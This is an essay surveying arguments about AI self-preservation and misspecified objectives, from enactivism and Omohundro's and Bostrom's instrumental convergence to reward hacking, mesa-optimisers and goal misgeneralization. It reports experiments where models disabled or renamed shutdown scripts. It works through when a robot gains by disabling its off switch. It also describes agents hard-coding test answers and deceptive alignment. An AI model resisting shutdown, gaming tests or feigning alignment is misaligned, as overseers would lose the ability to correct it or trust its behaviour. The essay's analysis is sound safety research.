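A language model needs chips and electricity to run, but nothing that keeps it in existence depends on its writing. If it stops writing, the power stays on and its parameters remain unchanged in storage. For the dependence to run both ways, according to Quanta Magazine, the model's output would have to maintain the model's own structure, which would otherwise fall apart, so that the wrong words would damage it. At present, in the magazine's phrase, "what it says has no bearing on what it is". The same is true of agents that carry out plans with many steps.

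*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Barandiaran and Almendros, who judged language models by three conditions for agency. A system must mark itself off from its surroundings, have standards of its own, and be the source of its interactions with the environment. They found that language models don't meet these conditions, partly because people have to maintain the models and partly because the loss used in training is external to the models' operation. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a language model can't evaluate its own output without outside signals.

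The enactive argument doesn't require an organism to choose its standards, so it can apply to a rabbit even though natural selection gave the rabbit its hunger. A hungry rabbit is closer to starving, so its hunger concerns something its existence depends on, whereas a model that predicts the next word badly is no closer to falling apart.

A more difficult reply is that a popular model does help to maintain itself, because its answers bring in customers whose payments keep the servers running. There may be a closed loop here, but it runs through the company, its staff and its customers, so the business is maintaining itself. An agent that earned money and rented its own server would come closer to self-maintenance. *OpenLife* (2026), which works towards artificial life using agents based on language models, defines life-like autonomy as acting so as to contribute to one's own continued existence.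 This agent would seem to qualify if nobody else paid its bills, since it would have to earn money to keep running. But it would still fall short of the organisation Di Paolo has in mind, where every part of the body depends on the others. If the agent ran out of money, its parameters would survive on a disk, and someone could restart it years later.

### Present organisation and past selection

Drexler and Boudry attribute AI systems' lack of a survival drive to how people make them. Enactivists look instead at how a system works now, so the two approaches can reach different conclusions about the same system. The programs in Tierra competed and evolved, but Di Paolo and Thompson argue that computation can model precariousness only in part, so evolution alone wouldn't give those programs wants. A hand-built robot with the right organisation, however, could have wants from the start, even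 though it hadn't evolved.

The two views also disagree about the goals of present systems. Boudry allows that a chess engine has a goal, limited to the game. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* treats such goals as fixed conditions imposed from outside, so the system has no standard of success of its own. An enactivist would therefore say that the goals people give an AI system still belong to those people, not to the system.

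Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, applied this kind of reasoning to AI shutdown in a September 2026 article for The Conversation, also carried in Romanian by Digi24. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued that evolution pushes organisms to survive and that survival is the most basic goal of any agent. Marshall replies that natural selection doesn't give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive, and that even if AI systems went through comparable selection, that wouldn't settle what continuing to operate means for any one of them.

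He then compares a rabbit running from a fox with an AI system that tampers with a shutdown script. Both actions help something continue. But even when the rabbit isn't running, it is breathing, digesting, repairing tissue and fighting infection. Every few days it rebuilds the lining of its gut from food absorbed through that lining. For Marshall, the rabbit's life consists of this activity. The rabbit is alive only while the activity continues, and death ends it irreversibly.

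In the shutdown experiments Marshall discusses, the models moved or renamed the shutdown script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless. This let them continue their task but didn't start any new activity to maintain the model. Marshall concludes that staying on isn't the same as staying alive, and that an unfinished task can be enough to produce resistance. His account is compatible with self-protection as an instrumental goal, but he denies that such behaviour shows a desire to survive.

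Deery (2020) argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that survival needs most fundamentally shape a species' intelligence and are the proper measure of it, whereas Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence does not require a survival drive. In Deery's view, AI developers would have to represent or replicate some equivalent of these needs, and he thinks it is unclear how they could do either with classical programming, deep learning or both. He concludes that nobody can yet build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way an animal is. This conclusion is about the kind of intelligence a system has and does not limit how well it could perform.

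### What would pass, and why it might be a poor tool

Di Paolo leaves open the possibility that something other than a biological organism could care about its survival. He told Quanta Magazine that one could imagine a "free artifact" with as much freedom as an animal. It would need a body, though not a human-shaped one. The body's parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that these dependencies would hold.

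His example is a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but practising can make it overheat. It must therefore manage its temperature and energy while keeping up the skills it needs to restore both. The robot vacuum cleaner that Marshall mentions, which returns to its charger, is much simpler. Its designers built in the recharging, and if the battery runs flat, the machine stays intact until somebody plugs it in.

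Di Paolo and Thompson's account casts doubt on whether anyone could build such a thing in software. They say that a model of an autonomous system isn't itself autonomous, just as a model of a river isn't a river. Programmers could make some variables decay over time, but this would only approximate precariousness. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes a more practical approach. It defines an artificial language-using agent as one that meets three engineered conditions at once: embodiment, participation in language with others, and precariousness. Disembodied language agents meet only the second condition, while existing models of autopoiesis meet the first and third. The paper presents the combination as achievable, but an enactivist could still ask whether the engineered precariousness is real or only simulated.

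A machine with real autonomy might not be much use. If a job might overheat Di Paolo's robot, the robot might ask to do it tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it probably wouldn't agree to go to Mars. He said it would answer, "That's too risky for me. You go." According to the magazine, a language model with real autonomy would sometimes stop talking to save its resources, and would be much less flexible because it would have its own interests and style.

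These predictions are about machines unlike any that exist yet. Sheepdogs and horses have strong survival drives and still do useful work, so a drive wouldn't make a machine useless. But their owners have to feed them, rest them and put up with some refusals. A company that wants an assistant available day and night has good reason to avoid building one with needs like these.

### Whether the motive matters

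Quanta Magazine concludes from the enactive premise that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and must be a system's core goal if the system has it at all. This contradicts the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve any goal. The magazine says there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and then trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to.

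Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this argument in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that pilots a robot across a street to fetch coffee. It won't drive the robot in front of a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. They argue that human survival instincts are one way to do the work of avoiding death while pursuing other goals. An AI system may do that work differently, but it still has to do it. They write that "the danger arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done", and add that a chess program can crush a human player without feeling competitive.

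This objection succeeds against the magazine's conclusion. The robot will avoid the truck even if an enactivist is right that it doesn't really want coffee or care whether the truck hits it. The objection requires only a system that acts to bring about a result and takes into account what would prevent it. Shah and colleagues' looser definition of a goal, competent behaviour in a given setting, covers such a system. Marshall doesn't make the magazine's mistake, since he says that resistance to shutdown can be dangerous even without a desire to survive. Avoiding trucks is harmless, though, and it takes further argument to show that a machine would also resist its owners.

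The enactive view can still predict that machines and living things will differ in when they stop protecting themselves. The coffee robot has a reason to avoid damage only while it has an errand to finish or expects another, whereas a rabbit has to maintain itself whatever else it is doing. So if resistance to shutdown is only a means to finishing a task, it should disappear when the task is complete or when an instruction puts shutdown first. Marshall mentions one experiment where such an instruction removed the resistance and a much larger one where some remained, for reasons that are still unclear.

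Remaining resistance wouldn't show that a model was alive, because it could also come from training or from imitating people. But if the resistance appeared across many unrelated tasks, it would be a drive in the sense of a standing tendency, even though an enactivist would deny that the model wanted anything. So the enactive view can't establish that AI systems will lack such drives.

The argument that only living things can want to survive bears more on whether shutting a system down wrongs it. If nothing is good or bad for a language model, shutdown can't be bad for it, even if it pleads to stay on. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Ciaunica (2026) imagines having to choose between such a machine and a silent premature infant when there are resources for only one. She sides with the infant because she holds that conscious experience requires autopoietic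 life, which makes the machine at best a mimic. This claim is stronger than Di Paolo's test needs, and it rests on a theory in which consciousness is fundamental to reality. Even without that theory, Di Paolo's free artifact would be a different case, because it would have something to lose and would still have a reason to avoid destruction if its task were cancelled.

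## The case that capable systems will protect themselves as a means to any goal

A robot that waits at the kerb for a truck to pass is protecting itself from an accident, which suits its owner. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that the same reasoning would lead a machine to resist an owner who tried to switch it off. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that these drives follow from having a goal and being good at reaching it, even if neither engineers nor evolution put them there.

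### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess and win. In a ten-minute talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he starts with self-improvement. If the robot finds a faster way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite its own software. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goal would spoil all those games, so it also has a reason to study its own design first and spell out exactly what its goal is.

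He also expects such a system to remove its own inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't fall into traps like this behaves as if it maximised expected utility. It acts as if it scored each possible outcome by desirability, weighted the scores by probability, and picked the action with the highest total.

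Other drives follow from that calculation. The robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, and it would resist being unplugged, because it would then play none. More computing power would improve its game, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) traces the harm to what the goal leaves out. Because nothing in the robot's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, counts murder as bad, the highest-scoring plan may be to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it.

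Omohundro doubts that simple prohibitions would help. If the operating system blocks the robot's access to its own code, that barrier becomes another problem for it to solve. If designers give it a revulsion against changing its code, it might build a second agent to do the forbidden computing. He grants that a system whose goal was to turn itself off would have no reason to protect itself, but *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) dismisses such goals as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

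Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects Omohundro's first drive, self-improvement, but grants that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without any help from AI. Omohundro himself warns that a rewrite could alter the robot's goal, which gives the robot one reason to leave its code alone. The case for self-protection doesn't depend on this dispute, because a robot that never improves itself still can't play chess if someone unplugs it.

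### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Like Zador and LeCun, he holds that an artificial mind needn't share the motives that evolution gave animals. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human values.

This is an instance of his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around it. So even if a sand-counting machine became extremely intelligent,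 it wouldn't have to conclude that counting sand was pointless. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to install.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about what such different agents would have in common. Bostrom holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five, and for each one his paper also contains reasons why an agent might not bother:

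| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around can keep working on its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | A later version with other goals would work for those | Others will only trust or trade with an agent whose goals they approve of |
| Thinking better | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or learning costs too much |
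| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | The agent has no use for it, or development costs too much |
| More resources | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | The agent can't acquire or use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom also disagrees with Omohundro about inconsistency. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never expects to meet one, or that refuses all bets, has little reason to fix its beliefs.

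He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and sometimes resists. He notes that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### The premises

Applied to being switched off, the argument has six premises. The label after each shows whether it concerns the system's capability, its goals or its situation:

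1. The system chooses actions by predicting how well each will serve its goal (capability).
2. It can represent its own shutdown and work out what would prevent it (capability).
3. Its goal is about future results, and shutdown would come before it had achieved them (goals).
4. The goal gives little weight to anything that resistance would damage, including the operators' wish to stop the system (goals).
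5. There is a real chance that somebody will switch it off, and nobody else would then do the job as well (situation).
6. It has some way of preventing this whose cost, measured by its own goal, is smaller than the benefit (situation).

If all six hold, the system will resist. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly divides the more extreme case of an AI system trying to take over into requirements for agency, the content of the goals and the incentives. A takeover attempt is also rational only if it has a realistic chance of success. Disabling one switch is much easier than defeating everybody who might object, so self-protection could appear in systems far too weak to take over.

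The premises also separate two claims that people often conflate: that power would be useful for most of the goals in question, and that superintelligent agents will pursue whatever is useful in this way. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes this distinction from Dmitri Gallow. The distinction also applies to survival. A chess engine would win more games if nobody ever unplugged it, but no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it.

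### A robot that wants only to deliver coffee

Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. Left alone, it succeeds with probability 0.90, because somebody may switch it off on the way. If it first disables its switch, it succeeds with probability 0.99. Let $c$ be any penalty its designers attach to disabling the switch. The robot compares

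$$U(\text{leave the switch}) = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(\text{disable it}) = 0.99 - c$$

and disables the switch whenever $c$ is less than 0.09. With no penalty it gains 0.09 by resisting. A penalty of 0.05 leaves resistance ahead by 0.94 to 0.90, while a penalty of 0.10 puts it behind, at 0.89. The calculation includes no survival instinct, and the robot needn't feel anything towards the person at the switch.

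The figures imply that somebody switches the robot off on one trip in eleven, since $0.99 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 0.90$. If the goal lasts longer, the same risk matters much more. Suppose the robot is to bring a coffee every morning for a year, with one point for each cup and the same daily risk that somebody switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver about 10 coffees before that happens. If it disables the switch on the first day, it can expect about 361. A designer who had set the penalty at 0.10, which was enough for a single errand, would now need one above 351. (Whether any penalty or other change to the objective can work in general is a separate problem.)

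### The 2019 exchange

Stuart Russell made a version of this case to LeCun in 2019, in the comments on a Facebook post where LeCun had shared "Don't Fear the Terminator". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so the best plan for fetching coffee always includes pressing it.

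Zador questioned whether this would be the best plan. He argued that attacking people would be a serious risk because they would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the coffee example, if disabling the switch carried its own chance $r$ of ending the errand, the robot would succeed with probability $0.99(1-r)$, which is less than 0.90 once $r$ is above one in eleven. The robot should therefore resist only if resisting is safer than leaving the switch alone. But Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

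LeCun said he understood the argument, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them terrible objectives without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. He also pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.

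That is true of a single errand, though even a limited goal may take longer to finish than it seems. Bostrom imagines an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, with each check worth a little less than the one before. It would have no reason to stop unless something else was worth more. A robot that was 99% sure it had delivered the right coffee might gain 0.009 from one more check and 0.0009 from the next. If its objective subtracted 0.001 for each check, it would check once and stop. So LeCun's reply works only if the robot's objective gives some weight to time or effort.

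Most of the exchange was about whether people could correct a bad objective in time. LeCun noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his side, because a powerful system had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as the kind of correction that governments and companies make all the time. But Facebook's ranking software had no way to resist the change. Omohundro's robot would resist when somebody tried to make it play checkers, and the argument is that people might not be able to correct a system like that. LeCun's answer was that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people. That is an advantage as long as the machine hasn't already blocked their access.

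Each of them conceded some points. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, that designing good objectives is hard and that people would make mistakes. He also agreed that instrumental goals influence behaviour, but thought them much weaker than built-in ones. He cited orangutans, which are intelligent but don't dominate one another. Zador agreed that making a machine's values match people's is an important unsolved problem. He also accepted that killing the human was a solution to Russell's problem, but said it was not a natural or likely one, and compared it to solving $X + Y = 4$ with 642 and −638.

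Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, agreed that people have more control over machines than over one another, and hoped that machines could learn moral objectives. But he couldn't rule out systems clever enough to defeat attempts to set their objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. Russell conceded the least, though he acknowledged that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset its objective. He wanted researchers to stop building machines around a fixed objective that the machine treats as fully known, which is a narrower conclusion than a warning about all AI.

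In his later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner complains that the participants missed the question they should have debated. They should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an agent learns to seek it, in a given environment and with given beliefs about which objectives the agent might have. Russell had shown that one simple objective makes resistance optimal. Zador used arithmetic to argue that such cases might be rare, and one example can't show how rare they are. Several researchers have since tried to prove theorems about this probability, and others dispute what the theorems show.

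### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares used the robot and the truck to argue that self-protection doesn't require instinct, and they make the same argument about resources. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a system needn't be greedy to acquire them. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, considers whether an AI might get enough and then leave people alone. Humans have plenty of space but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can keep the land they have and take more. An AI might likewise give up very little by leaving humanity alone, but it would give up something, and it would need a reason to do so. This is Bostrom's 32-paperclip argument applied to a very powerful system. The argument fails if the system gives even modest weight to what people want, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect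 a system to do so by accident.

Asked about the language model Claude, Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that an intelligent agent will work out that it must survive. Even if nobody gives the agent survival as a goal, he said, "it will derive this goal". This is stronger than Bostrom's claim that agents would care about survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". In that answer, Hinton did not say how much the agent would care about other things. A system that gives more weight to its owner's decision than to its job can realise that it must stay on to finish the job and still allow its owner to switch it off.

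### Why people sent for coffee don't behave this way

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that Hinton's argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. She said that if she asks someone to get her a cup of coffee, that person doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them.

The best answer is that people want many things besides the coffee. If a colleague might call off the errand, locking them in a cupboard would make the coffee more likely to arrive, but the person fetching it would lose a friend and probably a job, and most people would think it wrong anyway. In the terms of the example, $c$ is enormous. People also face practical limits. Bostrom points out that gathering resources may not be worth the investment for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face equally powerful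 competitors. People still protect themselves on errands when it takes little effort. They look before crossing the road, and most would argue if someone tried to take the cup away.

So if the argument is right, we should expect people to show restraint, because they value many things and have limited power. Mitchell herself gives a contrasting example, from an article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. A big corporation has the single goal of increasing value for shareholders, and can do great damage in pursuing it. She thinks people have modelled their fears about AI on corporations. Even if she is right, that doesn't show the fears are mistaken, because corporations show how an entity with one overriding goal can behave.

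Her objection does succeed against the claim that intelligence alone leads to ruthless self-protection, since humans are intelligent and usually don't behave like that. It also reasonably suggests that if language models can pick up a wish to survive from human text, they might also pick up people's habit of weighing friendships, rules and other people's wishes against whatever job they are doing.

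### What a system would have to be like

Mitchell also notes that nobody worries that Sora, a system that generates videos, will try to avoid a shutdown before it finishes a video. She thinks this is because Sora doesn't talk to people. Under the argument for instrumental convergence, the reason is instead that Sora turns a request into a video without choosing among actions that could affect whether it stays on. LeCun made a similar, broader point in 2019 when he said that the systems of the time carried out their tasks without regard to their training objective.

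A programming agent is a harder case, because it can pursue a goal from its prompt and read a file that describes when its own process will end. If it acts on its goal and can represent its own shutdown, whether it resists depends on what else it values. Omohundro's chess robot values only chess, and Russell's robot values only coffee. An agent could understand what its off switch does and still leave it alone if it valued respecting its owner's decision more than 0.09 of a coffee.

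## The case that objectives cannot be written down or trained in exactly

An agent that values its owner's decision more than its task will leave its off switch alone, but somebody has to give it that value first. Some researchers doubt that people can give a system exactly the objective they intend, even for a narrow task. Their argument doesn't assume that the system has a survival drive. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a case from 2002 in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design a circuit with its own oscillator, but instead found one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The circuit met its test in a way nobody intended, even though it had no drives and almost no capabilities.

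Errors can arise between the intended objective and the specified one, and again between the specified objective and the learned one.

### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse and colleagues ask when improving a system's score could make its behaviour worse. They call the score the proxy reward and what people actually want the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

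$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In the online shop, an agent that hard-codes the answers passes all three tests but gets other orders wrong. An agent that fixes the calculation but makes a rounding error on one test order passes two tests and gets nearly every real order right. The first agent scores higher even though it does the job worse, so the number of tests passed is a hackable proxy for correct discounts.

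Their own example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Designers could simplify the true values by leaving out a room or by ignoring differences between rooms, and either shortcut can be safe or unsafe:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0, but is worth 1 against their 2 |
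| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen by 2 to 1, but are worth 2.5 against its 3 |

Roughly, designers can leave things out as long as the omissions don't together outweigh anything they included.

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy in the top row becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

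Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Take any environment with finitely many states and actions, and consider all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set, then either they rank every policy in exactly the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum,

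$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits for less, and the rewards $R(s,a)$ are the weights. When two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Giving up a tenth of the attic for the whole kitchen is a change of that kind, and the set of all stochastic policies has room for it.

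Developers can't avoid the problem by considering only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only nearly deterministic ones, even if training is unlikely to produce any others. Both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a proxy that ranks the policies differently, isn't constant and can't be hacked. They find it by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. To use this method, a designer would already need to know the true reward.

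A guarantee for a finite set of policies can also be very limited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as canonical but "particularly strict", and proves a guarantee for a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the learned reward.

### What the theorem means for narrow tasks

Skalse and colleagues apply their result to narrow tasks, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. They write that if the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything people value, the two "will invariably be hackable". They suggest that reward functions must therefore either encode broad human values or risk hacking, and that other methods, such as imitating people, may be more promising.

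This is less alarming for a narrow task. The definition treats a missed benefit in the same way as a harm, but in the cleaning example the household loses only a clean kitchen that it never asked for. Skalse and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should specify what counts as a reasonable proxy, and should count something as hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. By that standard, a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom could be acceptable.

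The theorem also doesn't rule out an exact objective. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work by Jan Leike and others showing that, in principle, a reward function can make any desired behaviour the best-scoring one. In chess, the rules for winning are already the intended objective. But the theorem does show that we can't assume a nearly right objective is safe to optimise. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system will discover ways to raise its score that make its behaviour worse. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

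### Leaving out something that matters

The theorem shows that a better score can come with a worse result, but not how much worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that question for objectives that leave out some of what people care about. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, always want more of each, and have limited resources to divide among them. A robot gets an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving its score.

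Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention restricts them:

$$U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the service shifts attention towards these two, utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the service keeps shifting attention until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is now about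 14.1, lower than at the start, although the score has risen the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like, but only under certain assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so pushing one attribute ever higher eventually costs another.
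- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The robot goes on optimising the same objective without end.

A narrow task can violate the last assumption. The shop's agent has an hour and stops when three tests pass, so it has little time to sacrifice everything the tests leave out. The result applies better to a recommendation service that runs for years. It may also apply to the agent's training, where developers optimise it against the same kind of test over thousands of repairs.

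The model also contains two remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, a suitable proxy makes any gain in the score a real gain. But it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the objective with one that covers whatever they care about most at the moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with these corrections, so this remedy depends on corrigibility.

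### Reward is not a goal inside the system

Suppose that the shop's tests were perfect. Developers would still have to get the agent to aim at what the tests measure, and rewarding it for passing them might not do that. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people misunderstand what reward does. He is writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In their simplest form, each training step is

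$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,G\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ and $\eta$ are again the parameters and the step size, $G$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward is only a multiplier, so a reward of 2 pushes the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1. Nothing in the formula stores the reward in the network as something to aim for.

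Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Its training has strengthened computations for collecting rubbish, and pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead.

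Turner argues that training selects for anything that reliably goes with reward, such as rubbish being put in the bin, just as strongly as it selects for high reward. This is his reply to the usual objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that seek reward. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms must end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume a very thorough search. If people learned that way, Turner says, their learning algorithm could force them to cross the world to take cocaine, because the search would reveal how rewarding it was. A real agent that searched by trying every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

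Turner isn't certain of his account, and he thinks intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some extent. He also says he hadn't analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after training on text. His argument is weaker for these models because they have already been trained on text about rewards, so they might already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

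If Turner is right, a trained system is less likely to take over its own reward signal, which helps people who want clean objectives. But the same argument means that they can't install an objective just by writing the correct reward function. *Two notions of a goal* describes this as the difference between a success metric, which a learning process uses to adjust a system, and a target state, which the system tries to bring about when it acts.

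### Learned optimisers

Training could go further and produce a system that does some optimising of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and call a trained system that searches among options by its own criterion a mesa-optimiser. Training might produce such a system without anyone intending it, because searching is a good way to do the task. For instance, an agent that repairs unfamiliar bugs might do better by generating several possible repairs and ranking them than by applying remembered ones. It would rank them by whatever criterion had worked in training.

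Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system meant for one job might search powerfully enough to find extreme actions outside that job, and that the criterion guiding its search might match the specified objective only in training. In the most troubling case, which they call deceptive alignment, the system understands which behaviour is rewarded in training and produces it only as a means to some other aim. Developers could then learn very little about that aim from good behaviour in training.

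In 2019 this was mostly an argument about what could happen. Other researchers had designed search into networks and shown that networks can learn optimisation algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that lead to mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood, and that it might be possible to prevent mesa-optimisers altogether. They compared training that produces a mesa-optimiser to evolution producing human brains, but only as an "evocative analogy" that they didn't expect to survive close scrutiny.

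### Keys and chests

The first experiments on this gap looked only at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simple video games with a correct reward, then changed the surroundings. They said their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation; an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search.

In one game, the agent moved around a maze with keys and chests. It earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 generated mazes, the experimenters tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach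 the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Its average reward was much lower than in training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the game with numbers of keys and chests that make the ambiguity clear. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake does almost the same thing as one that values only chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless, and the agent that values keys makes long detours to get them. In the original experiment, the only penalty for a detour was that it delayed later rewards. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 0.1%, so a 100-step detour made the next chest worth about 10% less.

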